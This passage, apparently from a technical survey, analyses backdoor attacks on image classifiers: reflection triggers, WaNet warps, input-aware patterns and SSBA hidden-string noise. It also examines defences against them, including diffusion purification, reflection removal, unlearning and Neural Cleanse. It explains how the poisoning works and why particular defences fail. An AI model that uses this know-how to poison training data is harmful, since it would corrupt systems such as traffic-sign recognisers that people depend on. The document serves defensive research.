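| BDMAE | 0.30 / 97.72 | 98.20 / 1.77 | 14.64 / 77.18 | 97.50 |
| ZIP | 3.63 / 88.34 | 11.55 / 68.27 | 14.48 / 63.38 | 89.85 |
| DataElixir | 2.49 / 41.73 | 6.04 / 33.91 | 56.13 / 25.68 | 94.38 |
| SampDetox | 4.06 / 53.95 | 10.41 / 43.90 | 7.15 / 43.31 | 54.83 |
| SemPurify | 0.39 / 92.77 | 5.27 / 80.96 | 5.68 / 77.50 | 93.44 |

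Local repainting beat every diffusion method against the patch, including the one Yu and colleagues proposed. It was useless against the blend, which has no single region to repaint. A low attack success rate (ASR) can be misleading. DataElixir cut the patch attack's ASR to 2.49%, but the network misclassified more than half of the cleaned signs.

SampDetox did far less damage on larger photographs, where clean accuracy with the patch backdoor was 85.55% after cleaning. This fits Sun and colleagues' explanation that a diffusion model restores images in the style of its training images. If the inputs differ from those images, for example in resolution, the result can look right overall but be wrong in the details the classifier needs.

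*ODPure* (2026) states that any fixed purification strength is either too weak to neutralise the backdoor or strong enough to destroy real detail. SemPurify's guidance reduces this problem but does not remove it. When Yu and colleagues guided the restoration of blended photographs with tags alone, the ASR was 0.31%, but the network recognised only 60.22% of the triggered images. Adding the numerical features raised recognition to 77.65%, but it also raised the ASR to 6.11%. The features seem to contain some of the trigger along with the content.

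A defender who knows the blended picture and its ratio can do better than any of these by inverting the blend, as they would for a training image. They first need to establish that the input carries the trigger.

The good results on patches are also partly due to the patches' size. They measured 2 × 2 pixels on the small images, and blurring wipes out a pattern that small. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) found that ZIP left an ASR of 5.56% with a 3 × 3 patch on CIFAR-10 but 39.12% with a 7 × 7 patch. The paper's own method, TRIM, repaints suspicious regions one at a time and flags those that change the prediction. Its ASR was 3.30% with the smaller patch and 0.55% with the larger one. Some caution is warranted, because clean accuracy in the 7 × 7 test was higher with TRIM than with no defence. But *BadToken* (2025) also found that trigger patterns, especially patches,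 largely survived when ZIP purified the inputs to a model that describes pictures in words. A diffusion model that receives a blurred logo may well restore it.

Methods that search for the patch also have trouble when an image contains two. If either patch alone can activate the backdoor, repainting one doesn't change the prediction, and TRIM may flag neither. TRIM reduced the ASR from 91.56% to 3.45% in a test with two triggers, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy do not claim that this result holds for arbitrary combinations. A defender can cover both patches at once, but only if both are known, because any patch left uncovered still works.

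The purifier is another model that the user has to trust. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor in the diffusion model itself.

### Delay

Doan and colleagues found that Februus takes 6 to 30 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, and cite about 100 milliseconds as acceptable for a self-driving car. On a much more powerful card, Yu and colleagues measured 0.21 seconds for BDMAE, 0.51 for SemPurify, 1.04 for ZIP, 12.2 for SampDetox and 15.3 for DataElixir. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres in the time SemPurify takes and over 200 metres in the time DataElixir takes.

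Local repainting spends much of its time searching for the patch. TRIM starts with around 50 candidate regions in a typical photograph, and each repaint with Stable Diffusion takes 5.87 seconds. It keeps a record of regions it has already examined, so after 1,000 images it has to repaint only 28% of the candidates. If the patch is known, only one region needs repainting. A simple algorithm that fills the region from the neighbouring pixels takes 0.02 seconds, and the result may be good enough for a small patch on a plain background.

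## Reflections as triggers and the limits of reflection removal

A defender who knows a patch trigger can repaint that region and leave the rest of the image alone. This usually doesn't work for a reflection, which spreads over much of the image, as when a photograph taken through a window shows both the street outside and a lamp in the room. Liu and colleagues ran the same removal test on their reflection attack, Refool, as on the patch, perturbation and stripe triggers. On the German traffic signs, the attack success rate fell only from 91.67% to 85.01%.

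### How the attack makes a reflection

The attacker takes a clean image $x$ and a second photograph $x_R$, and adds them together:

$$T(x) = x + x_R \otimes k$$

The sign $\otimes$ stands for convolution, which replaces each pixel of $x_R$ with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. The kernel $k$ is the small grid of weights, and different kernels give three kinds of reflection. If $k$ is a single weight of 0.2, a pixel of 150 in the second photograph adds 30 levels to the image, and the reflection is faint but in focus. If $k$ spreads its weight over a neighbourhood, the reflection is blurred, as when the camera focuses on the scene behind the glass. Thick glass reflects light from both its front and back surfaces, so its kernel has two separate weights and the reflected object appears twice, slightly shifted.

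Each poisoned image gets a random photograph from a pool of 200 and a random kind of reflection. As with the other clean-label attacks, Liu and colleagues poisoned a fifth of the target class and left the labels correct.

They did not fill the pool at random. They started from 5,000 everyday photographs and trained a network on German signs with a random selection of them as reflections. For each photograph $x_R^i$ in the selection, they then counted how many validation images from other classes it pushed into the target class $t$:

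$$W_i = \#\{x : F(x + x_R^i \otimes k) = t\}$$

The highest-scoring photographs formed the next selection, and the process repeated. Photographs outside the current selection received the median score, so they could still enter the next round. The search found effective reflections within nine rounds, and Liu and colleagues used the same pool to attack all five datasets.

The poisoned images have no pattern of pixels in common, so the network presumably learns something that reflections share. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a separate group, offers some support for this. The researchers attacked models that answer questions about a car's camera images. A reflection made the models begin their answers with a long, irrelevant preamble, which would delay a driving decision. The backdoor transferred well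 between bicycles and motorbikes when the researchers trained it with reflections of one and tested it with reflections of the other. It was much weaker between unrelated objects, though sometimes still present.

The evidence for this transfer is thin. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the attack success rate never passed 46% in the main experiments. The paper also reports identical scores for two preambles at three of its four poisoning rates, which looks like a copying error. If the transfer is real, though, removing one particular reflection from the data doesn't remove the trigger.

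### One picture, two unknown layers

Even a defender who knows that the trigger is a reflection sees only the sum

$$I = T + R,$$

where $T$ now stands for the scene behind the glass (the "transmission layer") and $R$ for the reflection. If a pixel has a value of 120, the scene may have contributed 100 and the reflection 20, or the scene 90 and the reflection 30. Any picture $D$ that the defender adds to one layer and subtracts from the other gives an equally good solution, since $(T + D) + (R - D) = I$. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels supplies 150,528 numbers, and the two layers together have 301,056 unknowns.

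The defender already knew the striped trigger $R$, so only the scene was unknown and one subtraction recovered it. With a reflection, the defender needs assumptions about what scenes and reflections look like. When the method in *Unsupervised Single-Image Reflection Separation Using Perceptual Deep Image Priors* (2020) required only that the two layers add up to the photograph, the separation looked reasonable but remained highly ambiguous.

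Reflections are easier to remove with several photographs of the same scene. If the camera moves, the scene and the reflection usually shift by different amounts, and a polarising filter dims them differently. A car with a video camera could use the first effect, but someone cleaning a collection of single photographs has only one view of each scene.

### How the removal network separates the layers

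Liu and colleagues used a removal network described by Zhang, Ng and Chen (2018), in *Single Image Reflection Separation with Perceptual Losses*. It takes one photograph and produces two images, an estimate of the scene and an estimate of the reflection. During training it minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L = 0.1\,L_{\text{feat}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{excl}}$$

The feature loss $L_{\text{feat}}$ compares the estimated scene with the true one using the internal activations of VGG-19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. A slight difference in brightness has little effect on these activations, but a lamp's faint reflection left in the scene changes them more. The removal network also receives VGG-19's activations as input, with 1,472 numbers for each pixel, to help it recognise objects. If it can recognise a lamp in the sky, it can assign the whole lamp to the reflection.

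The adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ uses a discriminator like those in Februus, trained to distinguish estimated scenes from real reflection-free photographs. Training the removal network to produce scenes that the discriminator classifies as real discourages odd colours and faint remnants of the reflection.

The exclusion loss $L_{\text{excl}}$ rests on an observation about edges. The outline of a sign and the outline of a reflected lamp rarely run along the same pixels, so each edge in the photograph should belong to only one layer. At each pixel the loss multiplies the strength of the edges in the two estimates:

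$$\Psi(T,R) = \tanh(\lambda_T|\nabla T|) \odot \tanh(\lambda_R|\nabla R|)$$

Here $\nabla$ measures how quickly brightness changes, and $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_R$ bring the two layers to a comparable scale. For an edge of strength 1, with both scaling factors set to 1, the product is $\tanh(1) \times \tanh(0) = 0$ if the network assigns the whole edge to the scene, and $\tanh(0.5)^2$, or about 0.21, if it gives each layer half. Training therefore favours giving each edge to a single layer, though this loss alone doesn't determine which one.

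Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 5,000 artificial examples, each combining an indoor and an outdoor photograph, and on patches from 90 real photographs taken with and without a pane of glass. They blurred the reflection in every artificial example because photographers normally focus on the scene. The training data therefore contained few sharp reflections. In one photograph they show, the reflection is almost as sharp as the scene, and the network fails to remove it completely. Refool's in-focus reflections, which should appear in about a third of its poisoned images, resemble this case.

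Refool's reflections were also much fainter than those in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The usual measure of how close a picture is to the correct one is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, where higher is closer. On 20 real photographs, the PSNR averaged 17.66 before removal and 21.30 after it, which correspond to typical errors of roughly 33 and 22 levels per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. Liu and colleagues report two measures of how far their reflections altered the German signs, which imply about 9 and 14 levels. The whole reflection was thus smaller than the error the network left on its own test photographs. The network would presumably leave a smaller error on fainter reflections, but it was built to clean up photographs that people find spoilt, not to remove hardly visible reflections from traffic signs.

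### What remained after removal

The table gives the ASR on triggered test images, in per cent, before and after removal and retraining.

| Dataset | Before | After | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| German signs (GTSRB) | 91.67 | 85.01 | 6.66 |
| Belgian signs | 85.70 | 77.78 | 7.92 |
| Chinese signs | 91.70 | 83.09 | 8.61 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 81.30 | 68.42 | 12.88 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 82.11 | 36.93 | 45.18 |
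| ImageNet, DenseNet | 75.16 | 28.07 | 47.09 |

On the sign and face datasets, the ASR after removal is far higher than guessing or class imbalance could produce, so the backdoor clearly survived. The sizes of the smaller falls are less certain. In notes to their published code, Liu and colleagues warn that results vary with the network's starting weights and the optimisation method, and they leave this instability to future work. A fall of 6.66 points may therefore be partly due to chance.

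The ASR could stay high after removal even if the reflections were no longer obvious. Liu and colleagues cleaned only the training images, and they tested the retrained network on images with full-strength reflections. If the removal network took away half of each reflection, the retrained network could still learn to associate the faint remnants with the target class. The test images would then contain a stronger version of what it had learned, as with Turner and colleagues' corner pattern. Removal may have to be nearly complete before the ASR drops much.

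The ImageNet results look different. Liu and colleagues suspect that ImageNet photographs contain a lot of natural noise, which weakens any backdoor pattern and makes it easier to remove. They suggest that an attacker could compensate with stronger reflections. They tested neither idea, and the first fits poorly with their own results. If noise weakened the backdoor, it should also have made the attack less successful before removal, but Refool worked as well on ImageNet with ResNet-34 (82.11%) as it did on faces (81.30%).

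A simpler possibility is that the removal network worked better on these photographs. It relied on features from a classifier trained on ImageNet, and most of its own training examples were everyday indoor and outdoor photographs. Close-ups of traffic signs and cropped faces are less like those examples. The features were important to the network's performance. When Zhang and colleagues trained a version without the feature loss, its PSNR on real photographs fell from 21.30 to 19.07, a larger drop than when they removed either of the other two loss terms. This explanation also fits the similar falls with ResNet-34 and DenseNet, since both classifiers used the same photographs and removal tool. Nobody has tested it either, though Liu and colleagues could have done so by measuring how much of each reflection remained, since they had the original images for comparison.

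Some of the remaining 28% to 37% on ImageNet may not come from the backdoor, because reflections cause mistakes in ordinary classifiers too. Liu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labelled a black bear as a rocking chair, with 82% confidence, in a photograph with a natural reflection. As with the older attacks, the paper gives no ASR for a clean network, but guessing would account for only about 8%, so part of the backdoor probably survived here as well.

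### Filters that make no use of the trigger

Liu and colleagues also tried five general defences that require no knowledge of the trigger. Four of them alter the test images and leave the backdoored network unchanged. Image quilting rebuilds a picture from small pieces of other, clean pictures. Total-variation denoising produces a smoother picture that stays close to the original. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and pixel quantisation reduces the number of brightness levels. The fifth defence, mixup, instead trains the network on weighted averages of pairs of images, with their labels averaged in the same proportion.

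| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.30 | 91.67 |
| Quilting | 11.35 | 89.09 |
| Total-variation denoising | 85.43 | 89.84 |
| JPEG compression | 86.57 | 90.98 |
| Pixel quantisation | 86.30 | 91.01 |
| Mixup | 87.79 | 87.08 |
| Reflection removal | 86.41 | 85.01 |

These figures are almost certainly for the German signs, although the paper's caption attributes them to the Chinese signs. The first row matches the German results exactly, whereas the backdoored network for the Chinese signs had a clean accuracy of 95.01%. The ASR in the reflection-removal row is also the 85.01% reported for the German signs, not the 83.09% reported for the Chinese signs.

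Smoothing, compression and quantisation barely affected the attack. They are suited to small, irregular disturbances such as the perturbation in the CL attack. But a reflection consists of outlines, shading and large areas of colour, like the rest of the photograph, so a filter that erased it would have to erase much of the sign too.

The quilting result is weak evidence about the backdoor because the network recognised only 11.35% of clean signs after quilting, not far above the 7.7% expected from guessing. It may have been assigning most quilted images to the target class whether or not they had a reflection, which would produce both a high ASR and poor accuracy.

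Reflection removal lowered the ASR by 6.66 points, and mixup lowered it by 4.59 without using the trigger. Retraining only the last layer on clean German signs appears to have lowered it more than either. Liu and colleagues report that the ASR was "still above 60%" after 15 epochs of this retraining, which suggests a figure in the sixties. They present this as proof that Refool resists retraining well, and it does resist better than CL and SIG. But it also means that their defender who knew the trigger was a reflection, and retrained the whole network on cleaned images, ended up with a stronger backdoor than one who knew nothing about the trigger. Reflection removal did not harm clean accuracy, which stayed at 86.41%.

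### Variation or a weak removal tool?

Liu and colleagues attribute Refool's survival to its varied reflections, "randomly selected from the wild". The experiment can't establish this because the SIG and Refool tests differed in both the trigger and how accurately it was removed. The defender subtracted the exact stripes from the SIG images but had to use a neural network's estimate of the reflections. The ASR would also have stayed high if every image had contained the same reflection and the network had left most of it in place.

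Refool's attacker started with a pool of reflection photographs from the wild and kept those that worked best over repeated rounds of training and testing. None of the three older attacks chose its pattern this way. Part of Refool's strength after reflection removal may come from this selection, since a reflection that is unusually effective at full strength may remain effective after most of it is removed.

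Two further tests would have helped. In the first, the attacker would put the same reflection on every poisoned image and the defender would use the same removal network. An ASR still near 85% would suggest that the network was at fault. In the second, the reflections would still vary, but the defender would subtract the exact layer $x_R \otimes k$ from each image, which was possible because the researchers had made the images themselves. Subtraction would restore the originals except where pixels had been clipped, and the backdoor would disappear along with the reflections.

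A trigger that varies can still be removed, but the defender doesn't know the exact layer to subtract and has to estimate it from the picture. Judging by the ImageNet figures, a better estimate might leave much less of the attack. Liu and colleagues had already trained networks on different kinds of reflection. Before any removal, the ASR on German signs was 87.30% with in-focus reflections only, 90.46% with blurred ones and 90.33% with doubled ones. They could have run the removal network on each kind separately to see whether the backdoor survived mainly through the sharp reflections that the tool handles badly.

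The "white-box" defender in this experiment also knew less than the name suggests. They knew that the trigger was a reflection and which images contained one, but they did not use the attacker's 200 photographs. Liu and colleagues did not test a defender who had obtained this pool, perhaps along with the attacker's code. Such a defender could compare each poisoned image with every photograph in the pool. For about 150 poisoned German signs, that is 30,000 comparisons for each kernel, which a computer could do quickly. After finding the right photograph, the defender would only need to estimate the kernel before subtracting the reflection. The trigger would still vary from image to image, but removing it would be much more like removing the stripes.

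### Better tools, and ways to avoid the problem

Reflection removal has improved since 2018. In *Single Image Reflection Removal via Self-Supervised Diffusion Models*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) use two linked diffusion processes, one to reconstruct the scene and the other to reconstruct the reflection. Another network recombines the two layers, and training penalises any difference from the original photograph. The method therefore does not need pairs of photographs taken with and without glass, which are hard to collect. On three sets of test images, Lu and colleagues report a PSNR 0.50 to 3.84 decibels higher than that of competing methods, which corresponds to a typical error 6% to 36% smaller. They write that most methods trained on simple artificial examples struggle with real reflections, where several layers may overlap.

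Nobody appears to have repeated the Refool removal test with a newer tool. Liu, Wang and colleagues list reflection removal among the possible defences for their driving models but didn't implement any. The 85.01% figure therefore describes one removal network from 2018 and is weak evidence about what a defender could achieve today.

General image purifiers might work instead. *DataElixir* (2023) uses a diffusion model to clean a poisoned dataset before training, the stage at which Liu and colleagues removed their reflections. This may not be enough. When Sun and colleagues tested DiffPure, a diffusion purifier designed for disturbances too faint to see, it only partly removed backdoor triggers. Reflections may be harder still to remove, because diffusion models learn from ordinary photographs, some of which contain reflections, so a model that restores a natural-looking picture may leave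 a reflection in place.

A defender who controls the training can also delete poisoned images instead of removing their reflections, since the images may be easy to find even when they are hard to repair. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) includes an independent version of Refool, which needed poison in 2% of the training data to work at all well. In a plot of the trained network's internal activations, the poisoned images were clearly separate from the clean ones. The defender could delete that group and retrain, but would lose part of the target class. The same paper presents attacks designed to prevent this separation, so deletion would not work against every attacker.

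The other option is to add reflections. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest exposing a model to harmless reflections during training so that it learns to ignore them. For a sign classifier, the defender would lay random reflections over a fifth of the images in every class and keep the correct labels. Reflections would then be as common on stop signs as on speed limit signs, and the network could no longer use them to predict the target class. The defender would only need to produce reflections, which is easier than separating them from the scene. If the network has learnt to respond to reflections in general, the defender would not need the attacker's photographs either. However, Liu, Wang and colleagues make this suggestion in one sentence in a list of future work and give no results for it.

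## Triggers computed separately for each image

A defender who obtained the reflection attack's pool of photographs could search it for the one used in a given image. Other attacks compute the trigger from the image itself, so there is no pool to search. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls these triggers "one of the hardest defense challenges". It includes WaNet as an example, and Abad and colleagues also describe WaNet as "sample-specific", but WaNet applies the same transformation to every image. This difference matters to a defender who knows the trigger, because they need to learn a fixed transformation only once, whereas a generated pattern is new with every image.

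### One warp for every image

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends each poisoned image very slightly. For every pixel position, a warping field $M$ gives the horizontal and vertical offsets to the point in the original image that supplies that pixel's colour. If the offsets are 0.5 and 0, the colour comes from a point half a pixel to the right. No pixel lies exactly there, so the software uses bilinear interpolation, which averages the nearest pixels, weighted by distance.

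To make the field, the attacker lays a 4 × 4 grid of control points over the image and moves each by a random amount, on average about half a pixel in each direction. The software then interpolates smoothly between the points and clips any displacement that would reach past the edge. The field therefore depends on only 32 random numbers, two for each control point. The attacker draws them once and uses the same field for all training images and later attacks.

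The changes to individual pixels differ between images. A half-pixel shift does nothing to a plain sky but can change a pixel at the edge of a sign by 100 levels. A blended cartoon's changes also depend on the image, since it changes each pixel by $\alpha(v - x)$, yet researchers don't call that trigger sample-specific.

WaNet's attacker controls both the training and the data. When Nguyen and Tran trained only on clean and warped images, the network learned to respond to small pixel-level side effects of the warping, and Neural Cleanse exposed the backdoor by finding a few scattered dots that activated it. They therefore added a "noise mode". During training, 10% of the images get the field $M$ and the target label, and another 20% get $M$ plus random noise and keep their correct labels. To fit both groups, the network has to distinguish $M$ from other warps.

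### A new pattern for every image

In the input-aware attack, which Nguyen and Tran (2020) describe in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, the attacker trains a second network alongside the classifier. This generator $g$ takes a clean image and produces a pattern for it. The attacker applies the pattern like a patch, with a mask $m_x$ that another small network computes from the image:

$$T(x) = m_x \odot g(x) + (1-m_x) \odot x$$

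Nothing so far prevents the generator from producing one pattern for all images, which would make this an ordinary patch attack. Nguyen and Tran add a diversity loss, computed on pairs of images $x$ and $x'$:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{\|x-x'\|}{\|g(x)-g(x')\|}$$

If two images are 10 units apart and their patterns are 2 units apart, the loss is 5. Increasing the distance between the patterns to 20 units lowers the loss to 0.5, so training favours patterns that differ strongly.

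A pattern computed for one image could still trigger the backdoor on another, so the attacker also trains the classifier in a "cross-trigger mode". A tenth of the training images get their own pattern and the target label, and another tenth get a pattern computed for a different image and keep their correct labels. To fit both groups, the classifier has to check whether the pattern matches the image.

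Nguyen and Tran tested both additions on CIFAR-10. Without cross-trigger mode, accuracy on images with another image's pattern was only about 10%, as expected if the network assigned all of them to the target class, since a tenth of the test images belong to that class. Without the diversity loss, the generator produced the same pattern every time. The classifier then had to give identical inputs both the correct label and the target label, and its accuracy stayed at 10% even on clean images.

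### A string hidden in the picture

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) assumes a weaker attacker, who can poison the training data but cannot control the training. Its attack, often called SSBA, uses an existing technique for hiding messages in photographs. An encoder network adds faint noise to an image to encode a short string, such as the name of the target class. The attacker trains the encoder together with a decoder that recovers the string, while other loss terms keep the image looking natural. On ImageNet photographs, the noise typically changes a pixel by about 11 levels.

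The encoder fits the noise to each image, so no two images get the same noise. But the victim then trains the classifier in the usual way, on data in which 10% of the images are poisoned and mislabelled. This training has no equivalent of cross-trigger mode, so the classifier may respond just as well to noise made for a different image.

### Swapping the triggers

All three papers test their networks with the wrong trigger. WaNet adds random noise to its warping field, and the other two use a trigger computed for a different image. The figures are percentages.

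| Attack | Dataset | Clean accuracy | ASR, right trigger | Wrong trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Handwritten digits | 99.52 | 99.86 | accuracy 98.20 |
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | 94.15 | 99.55 | accuracy 93.55 |
| WaNet | German signs | 98.97 | 98.78 | accuracy 98.01 |
| Input-aware | Handwritten digits | 99.54 | 99.54 | accuracy 95.25 |
| Input-aware | CIFAR-10 | 94.65 | 99.32 | accuracy 88.16 |
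| Input-aware | German signs | 99.27 | 99.84 | accuracy 96.80 |
| SSBA | ImageNet, 200 classes | 85.5 | 99.5 | ASR 23.3 |
| SSBA | Faces of 100 people | 96.5 | 100 | ASR 98.1 |

The last column mixes two measures. Nguyen and Tran report how often the network still gives the correct label, while Li and colleagues report how often the attack works. In the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, a pattern computed for a different image sent at most 11.84% of the test images to the target class. One image's pattern therefore rarely works on another, especially since the network misclassifies 5.35% of clean images anyway.

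WaNet's figures come from a narrower test than it might appear. The added noise shifts each pixel's displacement independently, so the wrong warps are rough versions of $M$. The test does not include a different smooth warp, such as one a second attacker might draw.

SSBA's triggers are much less exclusive to their own images. On ImageNet, noise made for a different image still worked nearly a quarter of the time, against an ASR of 0.0% for a network without the backdoor, and on faces it worked almost every time. Li and colleagues suspect that the learned trigger generalises because facial features are so similar. They had also aligned and cropped the faces, which would make the images even more similar. A defender could therefore add the noise from one face image to others and treat SSBA almost as a fixed trigger, even though the attacker computes new noise for each image.

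### What one captured image reveals

Suppose a defender catches one triggered image and can find the clean original, perhaps because the attacker took it from a public dataset. With WaNet, the defender could estimate the warping field by comparing the two images, which is easier because the field has only 32 free numbers. The estimate would apply to every other image the attacker has warped, although plain areas of the captured image contain no information about the field there.

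Defenders will often lack the clean original of a captured image. *BEAGLE* (2023) describes a method for this case that uses an image generator to split captured images into a clean version and a trigger. Its examples include WaNet. One of its conditions for a good split is that the recovered trigger also makes the model misclassify other clean images. A correctly recovered input-aware pattern would fail that condition, because the attacker trained the model to ignore the pattern on any other image.

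For the same reason, an input-aware pattern is of little use for relabelled fine-tuning. A defender who pastes it on other images and trains the model on their correct labels repeats what the attacker did in cross-trigger mode. Similarly, a defender who knows that the attack is WaNet but does not have the warping field can train on randomly warped images with correct labels, but the noise mode has already taught the network to classify many warped images correctly.

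With enough captured examples, a defender could try to imitate the attacker's generator. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes defences that train a compact generator to turn clean inputs into triggered ones, then use its output to repair the model. As usual with recovered triggers, the result may differ from the attacker's trigger.

### Undoing a known warp

A defender who has the warping field can warp a triggered image back. For example, suppose a row of four pixels has a thin bright line at the third pixel, and the warp moves every sampling point half a pixel to the right. Each new pixel is the average of the old one and its right-hand neighbour, except the last, which has none and keeps its value. The defender reverses the warp by sampling half a pixel to the left.

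| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| After the warp | 100 | 150 | 150 | 100 |
| After the reverse warp | 100 | 125 | 150 | 125 |

The line is back in third position, but it is only 50 levels brighter than the first pixel instead of 100, and some of its brightness has spread to its neighbours. Both warps average pixels, which blurs fine detail. Gradual changes survive better, so a row of 100, 110, 120 and 130 comes back as 105, 110, 120 and 127.5, with errors only at the ends.

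The defender can in principle do better, because they know which pixels the warp averaged. The last pixel is 100, so the third must have been $2 \times 150 - 100 = 200$, the second $2 \times 150 - 200 = 100$ and the first $2 \times 100 - 100 = 100$. This restores the row exactly, but any error in one pixel spreads to the pixels before it. If image compression has changed the third value from 150 to 151, the same steps give 102, 98, 202 and 100, with errors that alternate in sign. In a row of 32 pixels, rounding alone could make the first pixel wrong by 31 levels.

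The simple reverse warp may be enough against a backdoor trained with the noise mode. The network has learned to distinguish $M$ from rougher versions of it, so moving the pixels approximately back should stop the backdoor from firing. The result is less predictable if the attacker left out the noise mode, because that network responds to pixel-level side effects of warping, and a second round of interpolation might add to them.

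The defender also has to decide which images to unwarp. Looking at them won't help much. After Nguyen and Tran explained the attack to 40 people and showed each of them 25 clean and 25 warped traffic signs, the participants mistook 38.6% of the warped signs for clean ones. The defender could apply the reverse warp to every input and accept a slight distortion of the clean ones. A network trained in noise mode might cope with this distortion, because it recognised images with other warps nearly as well as clean ones. A change in the predicted label after the reversal would also be a reason to suspect the input.

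Any such method has to be compared with purifiers that don't require knowledge of the warp. One of these, SemPurify, stopped most of the warp attacks in Yu and colleagues' test. Reversing the warp takes far less computation than purification, and should leave more of the sign intact if the warp field is accurate.

### Undoing a generated pattern

The generator is less useful for cleaning an input. To find what the attacker added, the defender would have to run the generator on the clean image, which is what they are trying to recover.

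The defender could start from a guess at the clean image and refine it. Suppose the generator adds a pattern equal to a tenth of each pixel's clean value, so a pixel of 100 becomes 110. The defender can take 110 as a first guess for the clean value, compute a pattern of 11 and subtract it from 110 to get 99. Using 99 as the next guess gives a pattern of 9.9 and a value of 100.1, which is close to the true 100.

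This works because a small error in the guess causes an even smaller error in the pattern. Suppose instead that the pattern changes by two levels for each level of change in the image, and is 10 when the clean pixel is 100. The guess of 110 then produces a pattern of 30 and a new estimate of 80, and the next round gives 140, so the error doubles each time. The diversity loss in the input-aware attack pushes the generator towards this second case, since it rewards patterns that differ a lot relative to how much the images differ. SSBA's encoder has no such loss, so guessing might work better there.

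The input-aware attack also replaces pixels. Where the mask is 1, nothing remains of the original value except any influence it had on the pattern. In Abad and colleagues' version, the triggered CIFAR-10 images kept little of the originals' structure. They scored 0.014 for structural similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.943 for WaNet.

Smoothing the images doesn't stop the attack either. When Nguyen and Tran smoothed them slightly, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 94.65% to 69.30%, while the attack success rate stayed above 99%.

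Experiments in which a defender cleans inputs with the attacker's generator are hard to find, so the guessing method's performance on real images is unknown. SSBA is easier to defend against if the attacker's files include the decoder, because the defender can run it on every incoming image and reject any that contains the string.

### Using the generator to retrain the model

The generator is more helpful for unlearning, where the defender starts from clean images and can make any number of triggered ones. SSBA's encoder takes 0.2 seconds per image, so 2,000 examples would take less than seven minutes. The defender's images don't have to resemble the attacker's. Li and colleagues' encoder activated the backdoor at least 99.9% of the time on photographs from another collection and on random noise.

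It is less clear whether an encoder trained by the defender would work. Li and colleagues found that an encoder trained on faces works for an attack on ImageNet, and the reverse, but they appear to have poisoned and trained a new classifier each time. Reusing an encoder saves the attacker some work, but the finding doesn't show that noise from one encoder would activate a backdoor planted with another's.

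Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, planted four backdoors (a patch, a blend, a clean-label attack and SSBA) and removed them by fine-tuning on real triggered images that had been relabelled. To test how thorough the removal was, they trained the repaired networks for five more epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the target label. The networks repaired with the true trigger kept a low ASR, much like networks that had never had a backdoor. Networks repaired by two leading defences that used no triggered images returned to an average ASR of about 82% and 85%.

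This is good evidence that having the true trigger helps, but weaker evidence about triggers that vary between images. The main results are averages over the four attacks, so the defense could have worked less well against SSBA than against the other three without changing the average much. SSBA is also a milder case of a varying trigger, because its noise encodes the same string in every image and the noise made for one image partly works on others.

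Unlearning has worked on WaNet too. Abdelraheem and colleagues used 2,000 triggered examples to cut its ASR in the image model CLIP from over 99% to at most 0.04%. Abad and colleagues report that relabelled fine-tuning did not fully remove the input-aware attack, which they attribute to its sample-specific triggers. But they did not have this problem with WaNet, which they place in the same category, so the likelier cause is the match between pattern and picture that only the input-aware attack trains into the model.

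## Retraining a model to ignore a recovered patch

The fine-tuning tests described so far used the attacker's own trigger. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) repaired the same backdoored networks using either a trigger computed from the model, the true trigger or clean images alone, so their results show directly how much knowing the trigger helps.

### Recovering the patch

The search uses the patch formula $T(x) = m \odot v + (1-m) \odot x$, but the mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so that gradient descent can adjust them. For a suspected target class $t$, it solves

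$$\min_{m,v}\; \sum_{x} \ell\big(f(T(x)),\, t\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}$$

over a set of clean images $x$. The first term is small when the network $f$ assigns the stamped images to $t$. The second is the size of the mask. Without it, the search could simply paint a picture of class $t$ over the whole image. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch keeps working on more than 99% of the images.

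A defender who doesn't know the target class runs the search for every class and looks for an unusually small mask. On a network that recognises 1,283 people, this took 5.2 hours, and dropping unpromising classes early cut it to 1.3 hours. A defender who knows the target class needs only one search.

Wang and colleagues tested six networks. They planted backdoors in four with the BadNets method, using a white square that covers about 1% of the image. These four networks recognise, respectively, handwritten digits, German traffic signs (43 classes), faces from YouTube videos (1,283 people) and PubFig faces (65 people). The other two recognise 2,622 people and were made with an earlier method, the Trojan attack. The attacker designs a trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons, then retrains the network without needing the original training data. One Trojan trigger is a square and the other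 is a watermark, and each covers 7% of the image.

On the BadNets networks, the recovered patch appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the square trigger. Its mask had a total size of 14.7 on the German signs, where the true trigger's was 16, but only 171 on PubFig, where the true trigger's was 576. On the Trojan networks, the recovered patch appeared elsewhere in the image and was 6 to 11 times smaller than the true trigger. All six recovered patches still worked on more than 97.5% of images, so a defender can't conclude from a high success rate that they have found the attacker's pattern.

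### Filtering inputs and pruning neurons

Two of the three defences use the network's second-to-last layer. Wang and colleagues compared its activations on clean and stamped images and ranked the neurons by the difference. The attack still worked when only the top 1% were kept and all the others were set to zero. On the German signs, the average activation of these top neurons was 43 for clean images, 270 with the recovered patch and 304 with the true trigger.

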